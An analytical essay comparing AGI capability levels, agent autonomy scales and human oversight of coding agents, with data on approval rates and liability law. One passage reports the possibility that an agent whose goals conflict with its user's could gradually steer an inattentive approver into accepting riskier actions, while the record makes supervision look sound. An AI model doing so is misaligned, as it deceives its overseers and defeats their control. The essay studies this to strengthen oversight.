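Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind began *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) by comparing nine definitions of AGI and similar ideas. One depended on consciousness, another on the ability to learn new tasks, and a third on turning $100,000 into $1 million within months. They preferred defining stages to arguing over a single threshold, and cited the SAE levels as a precedent that had "allowed for clear discussions of policy and progress".

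They set six principles for any definition of AGI:

1. Judge what a system can do, however it does it. It need not be conscious or think like a person.
2. Measure both generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do, and performance, meaning how well it does them.
3. Count mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system does not need a body.
4. Judge potential. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it from doing so.
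5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe the path to AGI as well as the end point.

The second and sixth principles led to a grid. Each system is classified by its performance level and as either narrow (built for a clearly defined set of tasks) or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in September 2023 |
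|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowds of online workers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
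| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90% of adults who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English essays, for example, is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The models in the last column are long out of date, but the thresholds still show what the team meant by each level.

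The grid can settle some arguments about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle so many kinds of task. OpenAI's charter has a much stricter definition, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The first definition matches "Emerging AGI" on the grid and the second matches "Exceptional AGI", so both sides could agree about what a given model can do and disagree only about the level at which to start calling a model AGI.

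A system with uneven abilities is harder to place. To reach a level, a general system must meet the threshold on "most" tasks, and Morris and colleagues hesitated to say what share that meant. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a system is at the 90th percentile on six of them, at the 50th on two, and below the 50th on the other two. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 90%, the system is two levels lower, at Emerging, because it reaches the 50th percentile needed for Competent on only eight tasks. The team expected the right share to be very high but below 100%, which favours the stricter reading.

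"Levels of AGI" does not propose a test, because choosing the tasks would need a wider range of people. There is therefore no agreed way to measure the AGI levels. Unlike an SAE level, though, an AGI level could in principle be determined by a test, if testers kept adding new tasks.

A system may do worse in ordinary use than on a test, even a good one. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 performed at the Expert level, because it produced better pictures than most people can draw. They thought it might reach only the Competent level in practice, because many users could not write the instructions that got the best results.

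### A separate scale for autonomy

The team then added a second scale, which describes how a person and an AI system work together:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Some of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Nothing new |
| 1, Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Grammar checker | Loss of skills |
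| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Code-generating model | Too much trust |
| 3, Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | People treating the AI as human |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does smaller parts | AI used for scientific discovery | Mass job losses |
| 5, Agent | The AI works by itself | Autonomous personal assistant, not yet possible in 2023 | An AI pursuing the wrong goals, or power in few hands |

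Morris and colleagues separated capability from autonomy because a more capable model makes more of these arrangements workable but doesn't determine which one people should choose. In their driving example, even if Level 5 cars were everywhere, people might still want a Level 0 car to teach a learner, take a driving test or enjoy the drive. They might also need one when bad weather made the sensors unreliable.

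The risks also depend on both scales. A hospital that used the same model to send appointment reminders by itself and to suggest diagnoses to a doctor would have to worry about different mistakes in each case. The team expected an Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes than a weaker system but to threaten more jobs, and thought extreme risks were most likely to emerge at the two highest capability levels.

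Scoring autonomy and generality separately answers one criticism of the SAE levels, that they combine two dimensions in one number. An airport shuttle would score high for autonomy and low for generality, making it clear that its Level 4 rating doesn't make it more capable than a Level 2 car that can cross a city.

The autonomy levels are not fully separate from the AGI levels, because the autonomy table also lists which AGI levels "unlock" each one. Autonomy Level 5, for example, is likely to work only with an Exceptional AGI or better. This is only a prediction of when Level 5 would succeed, and a company could still try it earlier.

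At about the same time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced a different kind of scale, AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The AI levels classify a model by the harm it could do and specify the precautions its maker must take. A model's safety level therefore doesn't show how much a person is involved in a particular product.

### Stages or a profile?

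OpenAI told its employees about its own five-stage scale at a meeting on 9 July 2024. It planned to show the scale to investors and others, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Defines Five Steps From AI to AGI* reported, but Bloomberg heard about it from a source first. The Decoder lists the stages:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
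4. Innovators, which can invent things
5. AI that can do the work of a whole organisation

The source said OpenAI was close to the second stage. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared the scale to those for self-driving cars. Like the SAE levels, OpenAI's scale combines more than one kind of progress in a single ranking. Reasoning and inventing are abilities, whereas taking actions also depends on the tools and permissions people give the system. A model that could only answer questions might suggest a new drug, which would make it an innovator without first being an agent.

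Fortune (2024) asked which stage counted as AGI and where superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) fell on the scale. The stages as reported also lack percentiles like Google DeepMind's, so two people could easily disagree about whether a model had reached a given stage.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a separate score in each of ten areas of human thinking, instead of placing them at a stage. The areas are based on a psychological theory of intelligence, and each counts for 10% of the total. They include mathematics, reading and writing, working memory and the ability to store new long-term memories. A total of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

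The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show where a system is weak. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero for storing memories would score 90%, which sounds very close to AGI, but an employer would find that it learned nothing from one week to the next. Morris and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, when they recommended that the documents published with each model describe its mixture of performance levels.

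Google DeepMind has since moved towards profiles as well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by a team that included Morris and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, lists ten mental abilities, such as attention, learning and social understanding. It proposes testing AI systems and a broad sample of adults on the same tasks, then plotting each system's results against the human range.

Legg also still uses a threshold, "minimal AGI", by which he means a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. This is close to the Competent level on the 2023 grid, except that high average performance can't make up for an inability to do one of these kinds of tasks. A system that beat most specialists at mathematics but couldn't learn a simple new routine would fall short, since almost anyone can learn one.

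### The AGI clause

For several years, whether OpenAI had built AGI also mattered financially. Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's announcement of the partnership described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. Its 2018 charter had defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that had expertise in all those fields but acted only on request might fit the 2019 description but not be autonomous enough for the charter's definition.

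OpenAI said the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Fortune (2025) described this arrangement as a possible source of leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

A later agreement apparently used a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 contract. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This would be easier to assess than general intelligence, though people could still dispute what a system "could" earn. But the test measures potential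 profit rather than generality, so a narrow product that sold extremely well might pass.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but the published summary gave it no power to make a declaration itself. By then less depended on the answer, and less still after the companies changed their agreement again in April 2026. The table follows the summaries by OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026):

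| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Revenue share | Until the panel verified AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever its technology achieves |
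| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |

In February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded from the April terms that the AGI clause was gone. They are clearly right about the revenue share, but what happened to the research rights is less certain because the April announcement doesn't mention the expert panel.

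OpenAI could free itself from obligations by claiming a higher level, whereas carmakers in California had gained from claiming a lower one. Adding outside experts reduced that problem, and it no longer affects the revenue share, which now depends on fixed dates instead of AGI.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels based on the role of the person using the agent. It defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and distinguishes this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

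Feng and his colleagues, at the University of Washington, treat the level of autonomy as a choice developers make. To show this, they keep the model, its tools and the computer the same and vary only the level. In each case the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user can control it |
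|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user runs the project | Decides the plan and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work, perhaps reading reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3, consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for the user's preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
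| 4, approver | Works alone until it needs a password or permission for an important action | Chooses beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or refuses them |
| 5, observer | Produces the whole report and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues think Level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes would have serious consequences, and Level 4 suits jobs with many small decisions. They accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Level 5 might still make sense in a closed simulation, or for material so complicated that human corrections would make the result worse.

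Morris and colleagues had already written that the best level of autonomy need not be the highest a model can support. Feng and colleagues add a detailed account of what each level means for the user and raise questions that developers have yet to answer, such as how to stop people at Level 4 from approving everything without reading it.

In this framework, the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI agent. So a medical agent could operate at Level 1 under the close direction of a chatbot, with no person checking either one. Someone who saw only the medical agent's level might think a human was in charge.

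### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would give it a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

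The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer that let the agent edit a database, for instance, would have to renew the certificate, though a minor update could get a quicker review. J3016 has no comparable procedure.

Certificates could help developers combine agents from different companies. A group of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit them.

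They could also correct a weakness in company safety policies, which are often based on whether a model can complete a risky task by itself. Suppose one agent can earn money without help and another needs its user to click "approve" once. A pass-or-fail test makes the second agent look much safer despite this small difference.

To determine an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". Testers choose a pass mark and first let the agent work alone. If it fails, they repeat the test with more and more help, starting with simple approvals. The level depends on the least help with which the agent passes. With an invented pass mark of 80%, the results might look like this:

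| Help available | Tasks completed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | Not Level 5 |
| Approvals and passwords | 74% | Not Level 4 |
| Advice and feedback as well | 86% | Level 3 |

However, this partly measures capability, which the framework is supposed to keep separate. If the developer switched to a better model without making any new decision about the user's role, the agent might complete 85% of the tasks alone and move from Level 3 to Level 5. Lowering the pass mark could also raise the agent's level.

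The test also works badly for one dangerous kind of agent, which never asks for help and often makes mistakes. Such an agent would fail the first round even though its design is plainly Level 5, and it couldn't then be given more help, because a Level 5 agent has no way to accept any. A certifying body would probably have to assess the design and the test results separately.

### Two other scales for agents

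In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) proposed a five-level scale based on how much a model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written, and at the third, it chooses which tools to use and how. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue. At the highest, a "fully autonomous" agent writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing fully autonomous agents mainly because they think the risks to people grow as users hand over more control.

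A programmer could apply much of this scale by reading the code, without watching anyone use the software. Feng and colleagues consider this a cheap and safe first check, but think it misses how the user and the agent work together.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considered levels as a way for companies to govern their agents. Its chief executive, Jim Reavis, described systems that already changed live software and carried out financial transactions without a person approving each action. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, proposed six levels that deliberately echo J3016:

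| Level | What the AI may do | Who might authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Give information or advice | Not specified |
| 1, assisted | Act after a person approves each action | The business owner |
| 2, supervised | Carry out a plan that a person has approved | A manager and the security team |
| 3, conditional | Act freely within set limits and ask for help beyond them | A formal review board |
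| 4, high autonomy | Work across a broad area while people watch for problems | Senior executives |
| 5, full autonomy | Set its own goals | Nobody yet, since Reavis thinks it unsuitable for companies |

For example, a Level 3 agent might approve expenses of up to $1,000 and send larger claims to a person. Reavis insists that software must enforce such limits. A written rule that an agent may change only test systems won't stop it from changing the live ones if it has the password. He also suggests that an agent could drop from Level 3 to Level 1 when something looks wrong. Companies might review a Level 1 system once a year and a Level 4 system every week, he suggests.

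Like Morris and colleagues, Reavis doesn't think autonomy alone determines risk. Within set limits, an agent that can sort files is much less worrying than one that can make payments. He therefore wants companies to consider both an agent's level of autonomy and what it can do, and to add safeguards for payments at any level.

His account of the driving levels is too favourable. He says that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand them, but the surveys of drivers do not support this. He also says that the levels have helped to define liability, although J3016 states that it is not meant for this. But he offers his own scale for discussion, and asks whether three levels would be enough and how an auditor could verify that an agent was operating at its stated level.

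### One coding agent, three schemes

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace the login system on a company's website. The agent writes a plan, which the developer approves after asking for one change. The agent then edits 40 files, runs the tests and fixes what fails. The developer can message or pause the agent, and if it needs a password, it stops to ask for one.

This is Level 2 on Reavis's scale, because the developer approved a plan and not each edit. It is Level 3 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, because the agent plans and does the work, and the developer acts as a consultant who gives feedback.

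The agent is harder to place on Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale. They gave a code-generating model as an example of Autonomy Level 2, where the AI does substantial work when someone asks for it. The agent started only when the developer asked, but it then led the work while the developer gave guidance, which fits their description of Level 4. The example may be out of date, because in 2023 a code-generating model mostly produced pieces of code for a programmer to use.

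Developers can often change how much an agent asks them, so the same agent could have other levels on other days:

| How the developer sets up the agent | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks before every edit and command | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| It asks for approval of the plan | 2 or 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It works freely on test systems and asks before touching the live site | 2 or 4 | 4 | 3 |

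Feng's and Reavis's schemes at least rank the arrangements in the same order, with a higher number for an agent that asks less often. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, all three arrangements appear to be at the top level, because the agent writes and runs new code in each. A program that booked flights without asking anyone, using only tools its programmers had supplied, would be one level lower.

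If a company banned agents "above Level 2" from working on customer data, the agent with the approved plan could do the work under Reavis's scale but not under Feng and colleagues' scale. The names of the levels also vary in meaning between schemes. A "consultant" is the AI in Morris and colleagues' scheme but the user in Feng and colleagues'. OpenAI called its web-browsing agent Operator, but Feng and colleagues put it at Level 2, where the user is a collaborator, and use "operator" for the user at Level 1.

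An agent's level may change during a job. The developer is a consultant while discussing the plan, but closer to an approver during the next hour, when the agent would interrupt only for a password. The Defense Science Board had the same difficulty with drones in 2012, and Reavis lists the problem among his unanswered questions.

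## Would levels for AI repeat the problems of driving levels?

Within four years of SAE's first edition, California was using the driving levels as a legal boundary. The AI scales have no such role yet, so people can still look for faults before anyone depends on the numbers. The driving levels had six:

1. The maker assigns the level, and nobody else can test it.
2. One number merges several things, such as the division of work and the conditions in which a system works.
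3. The level describes the role a person should play, not how well people perform it.
4. People read the classes as a ranking.
5. The label fixes which rules apply, so makers gain from choosing a convenient one.
6. Nobody clearly answers for what happens during a handover.

The table shows whether each of the five main AI scales avoids these faults. "Partly" means a scale avoids some of the fault, and a scale that doesn't address a fault counts as keeping it.

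| Fault | Google DeepMind's two scales | OpenAI's stages | Five user roles (Feng) | Control of the program (Mitchell) | Company authorisation (Reavis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker assigns the level | Partly | Keeps | Avoids, if certified | Avoids | Partly |
| One number merges several things | Mostly avoids | Worsens | Partly | Mostly avoids | Partly |
| Role, not performance | Partly | Mostly avoids | Keeps | Avoids | Partly |
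| Read as a ranking | Keeps | Worsens | Partly | Keeps | Keeps |
| Label fixes the rules | Not so far | Not so far | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Nobody answers at handover | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Partly |

Outsiders can refute a claim about an AGI level. As Morris and colleagues point out, they only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They can't refute a claim about an SAE level this way. But a company that announced an AGI level today would be assessing its own system, because there is no agreed set of tasks to test it on.

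Google DeepMind's separate autonomy scale repeats more of the driving levels' faults. Its top level, Level 5, assumes that the AI acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should. A company that called its product Level 5 would be promising that the product behaves this way, but customers could easily think that tests had shown it.

Ranking systems by ability is reasonable, since a system at the 99th percentile is better than one at the 50th. Numbering levels of autonomy is riskier because it makes more independence look like progress. A single scale of autonomy also can't represent a system that is highly automated but still leaves people with a great deal of control. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who observed that such systems are possible.

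OpenAI's stages do worst at avoiding the problems of driving levels, because they put reasoning, acting and inventing in one sequence and the company reports its own progress. But OpenAI used the stages to describe where it was heading, not to assign responsibilities.

Feng and colleagues best address the problem of makers assigning levels, since they would have an outside body test each agent. However, they suggest that Level 4 and 5 agents might face more rigorous evaluation of how they plan. A developer would then have a reason to aim for Level 3, perhaps by adding a plan for users to review that most would click past. They also don't say how an agent should respond when its user asks to take over, or who is responsible for half-finished work.

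Mitchell's scale is the easiest to check, but it leaves out the human's role. Reavis's scale identifies someone who authorises each level, but that person may be a manager who gave approval months earlier, while a different employee receives the request for help at night.

### How people supervise agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether people perform the role that a level gives them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically.

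People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, ending when the agent stops or the user interrupts it.)

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous, though some of the corrections may have done so. The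 interruption rate is therefore a better measure of how people steer the agent than of how many harmful actions they catch.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are rather like a car's takeover requests and have the same weakness, because an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake won't ask about it.

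Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This is an upper bound, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in the work that is hardest to check.

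These figures show how often people were present, but not whether they would notice a harmful action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with the agent. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.)

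Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This fits the vigilance research Bainbridge cited in 1983, though testers who got through 50 requests may also have differed from the others.

The testers in this experiment worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly, because it published the result in a product announcement to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. But the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

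In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may have rejected more plans because plans involve taste as well as safety. But plans are rarer and easier to understand than a stream of commands, so asking people about them may be a better use of their attention, although reviewing a plan won't catch a harmful command that isn't in it.

### A harmful action every eight days

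A small calculation shows how the number of requests and the quality of review combine. All its numbers are invented except the 13.6% catch rate.

Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve 120 actions a day, and one in 400 is harmful. That makes 0.3 harmful actions a day. If the employee catches 60% of them, the employee still approves 0.12 a day, or about one every eight working days.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that pass per day | One passes about every |
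|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who catches 60% | 0.12 | 8 days |
| One reviewer, who catches 13.6% as in the experiment | 0.26 | 4 days |
| Two reviewers, who each catch 60% independently | 0.048 | 21 days |
| Software passes on 10 requests a day to one reviewer, who catches 90% | 0.057 | 18 days |

In the last arrangement, the software lets through a tenth of the harmful actions and the reviewer misses a tenth of the rest. One good reviewer reviewing ten requests does almost as well as two mediocre ones reviewing 120 each. The two reviewers would do worse than the table shows if they tended to miss the same harmful actions, for example because both trusted the agent's explanation.

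A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. In this example, someone who caught every harmful action and rejected nothing else would approve 99.75% of requests. The 97% figure from Claude Code is therefore weak evidence of carelessness by itself, and the experiment with the planted command is much stronger evidence. An employer could run a similar test with harmless planted requests to measure its own reviewers' catch rate.

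Careful review also takes time. Reviewing 120 requests at two minutes each would take four hours. If an employer allowed half an hour, the reviewer would have 15 seconds per request.

### What "approver" says about liability

Suppose the employee works for a company that stores people's photographs and, on the eighth day, clicks "approve" on the harmful action, which deletes some customers' albums. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the agent is at Level 4 and its user is an approver.

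That label shows whose permission the agent needed, but not who must pay the customers. A court would ask what the request looked like, whether the employee could have understood it, and how many other requests had come in that day. It would probably also ask who set the workload and whether the developer knew that people tend to approve such requests without reading them carefully. The label might count against the employee, as "Level 2" counted against drivers, because it implies that checking was the employee's job.

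The employer would often be liable to the customers for the employee's carelessness, and might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. The contract between the employer and the developer could affect who pays more than any level assigned to the agent. The employee could still lose their job over a mistake that the arrangement made almost inevitable, which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

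Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually get an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions. The record would then contain a human approval for every step, making the supervision look better than it was.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the approver's job. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help employers select job applicants. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively, override their output, and stop them safely. The company that develops the system must also help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

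The act requires oversight to suit a system's risks, context and "level of autonomy", but it has no numbered levels. A company's duties depend on its role. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system, called the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Giving an untrained employee 120 requests a day would be hard to reconcile with this. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the system if it has reason to think the system presents certain serious risks.

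The act generally requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before a deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control.

A company can't avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules by adding a person to approve the system's decisions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so doesn't affect whether it is high-risk. In California, by contrast, a carmaker can avoid the permit rules if its system needs a supervising driver. The EU still allows some self-classification, though, because the act exempts some systems on its high-risk list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, and the provider makes the first assessment of whether its system qualifies for an exemption.

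None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, which includes recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation.

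The photograph company's agent would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act. Even if it did, the Act doesn't itself provide compensation, so the company's customers would have to seek it elsewhere.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help them more. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data without proving that the maker was careless. They normally have to prove that the product was defective, but when the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely.

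Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's mistake both contribute to the harm, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. The storage company's employee is a third party, so their approval of the deletion would not reduce what the agent's maker owed the customers. If a customer had run the agent at home and approved the deletion, the court could reduce the compensation because the customer was partly at fault. The same approval, at the same autonomy level, would affect compensation differently depending on who gave it.

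(The directive does not help businesses that lose their own data or money. They have to rely on contracts and ordinary negligence law.)

A narrower California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The photograph company and the developer could therefore blame each other or the employee, but neither could blame the agent alone. This prevents a case in which nobody is held responsible, but a court would still have to divide the responsibility.

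Singapore has issued guidance for companies that use agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists four steps: assess risks and limit agents' powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls, and train users. A summary on Mondaq includes autonomy among the factors to evaluate, along with the sensitivity of the data and the systems an agent can reach. This makes autonomy one input to a risk assessment instead of relying on a single number, but companies can ignore guidance more easily than law.

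### Where agents differ from cars

Time is the biggest difference in the agents' favour. A car that asks for help at 130 km/h needs an answer within seconds, while an agent that wants to send an email can usually wait until the morning. In this respect it is more like a train. (Not every task pauses safely. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.)

People can also undo many of an agent's actions. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent with the same proportion would still take about one irreversible action in every 125. Claude estimated the figure from limited context, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before undoing it, and people who read a leaked document will still know what it said after it is deleted.

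Agents are also harder to classify than cars because a user can give an agent more autonomy in the middle of a task, while a driver can't turn a Level 2 car into a Level 4 car by changing a setting. According to the August figures, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

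Companies can also change the user's role without changing the underlying model. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans used an automated check by default instead of asking the user to approve each action. It is unclear who counts as the approver on Feng's scale when software approves the actions.

Anthropic's researchers concluded that autonomy results from the model, the user and the product together, rather than being a fixed property of the model. Feng and colleagues treat it mainly as the developer's choice. They can both be right, since a developer can set the maximum autonomy while the user determines how much of it the agent uses. But a level that records only the developer's design would not show whether a user had turned off the approval prompts.

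Control may also be split between several companies. One might train the model, another build the agent, a third supply a payment service and a fourth employ the person who uses the agent. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from another company's agent into a single session, or see whether someone reviews the work later. A carmaker selling a Level 3 feature knows much more about the arrangement it is responsible for.

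Finally, the reviewer may not understand the work. Most drivers recognise a stopped lorry, but many people couldn't tell whether a line of code would delete a folder or only list its contents. Software is one of the easier fields to check, because people can often run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic's researchers expect checking to take more effort in law, medicine and finance. A person who asks an agent for legal advice because they can't afford a lawyer can't properly review that advice, whatever the agent's level.

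### The case for agent levels

The best argument for levels is that people need a way to describe how much an agent does without them. A hospital that buys software can't inspect every setting, and a contract term such as "the agent must ask before changing a patient's record" is useful only if both sides understand it the same way. A short scale gives them a starting point. The AI Act already requires oversight to suit a system's "level of autonomy", so whoever writes the missing standards will need a way to compare systems.

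Agents also provide a detailed record of what happens, which cars lacked when SAE wrote its definitions. Logs can show how often an agent asks for permission, how long it works alone and how quickly people respond. An auditor could base the level partly on these data rather than entirely on the developer's intention. If a certificate also lapsed when the agent's tools or permissions changed, as Feng and colleagues propose, it would be considerably better than a carmaker's declaration.

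This case is convincing for a level that applies to one configuration and comes with a description of what the agent can reach. It is much weaker for a single level assigned to the whole product, because a user could make that level inaccurate within minutes by changing the configuration. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its evidence on approvals supports the argument. A law that rewarded companies for placing agents at the "approver" level could lead people to approve many actions with very little review.

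### The case for duties attached to roles

Duties attached to roles don't depend on assigning the system the right level. If the law makes the deployer responsible for competent oversight, that duty remains when an employee clicks "don't ask again", so the deployer has a reason to prevent such clicks. The maker stays responsible for foreseeable misuse whatever it calls the user. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act works in a similar way for self-driving cars.

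Roles can also divide responsibility within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the EU's code for makers of general-purpose AI models does this. Companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement is the most important because people who lack those resources can be blamed for failures but can't do the work needed to prevent them.

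Victoria McClune argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (2026) that the human in the loop "needs a real job". For the employee at the photograph company, that would mean fewer requests, enough time for each, and the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager.

The main objection to role-based rules is that a company can fill a role without providing effective oversight. It could appoint a trained overseer with full authority who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Role-based rules therefore need evidence of performance as much as levels do, and a regulator would have to ask what share of dangerous commands overseers catch, as well as who holds the role.

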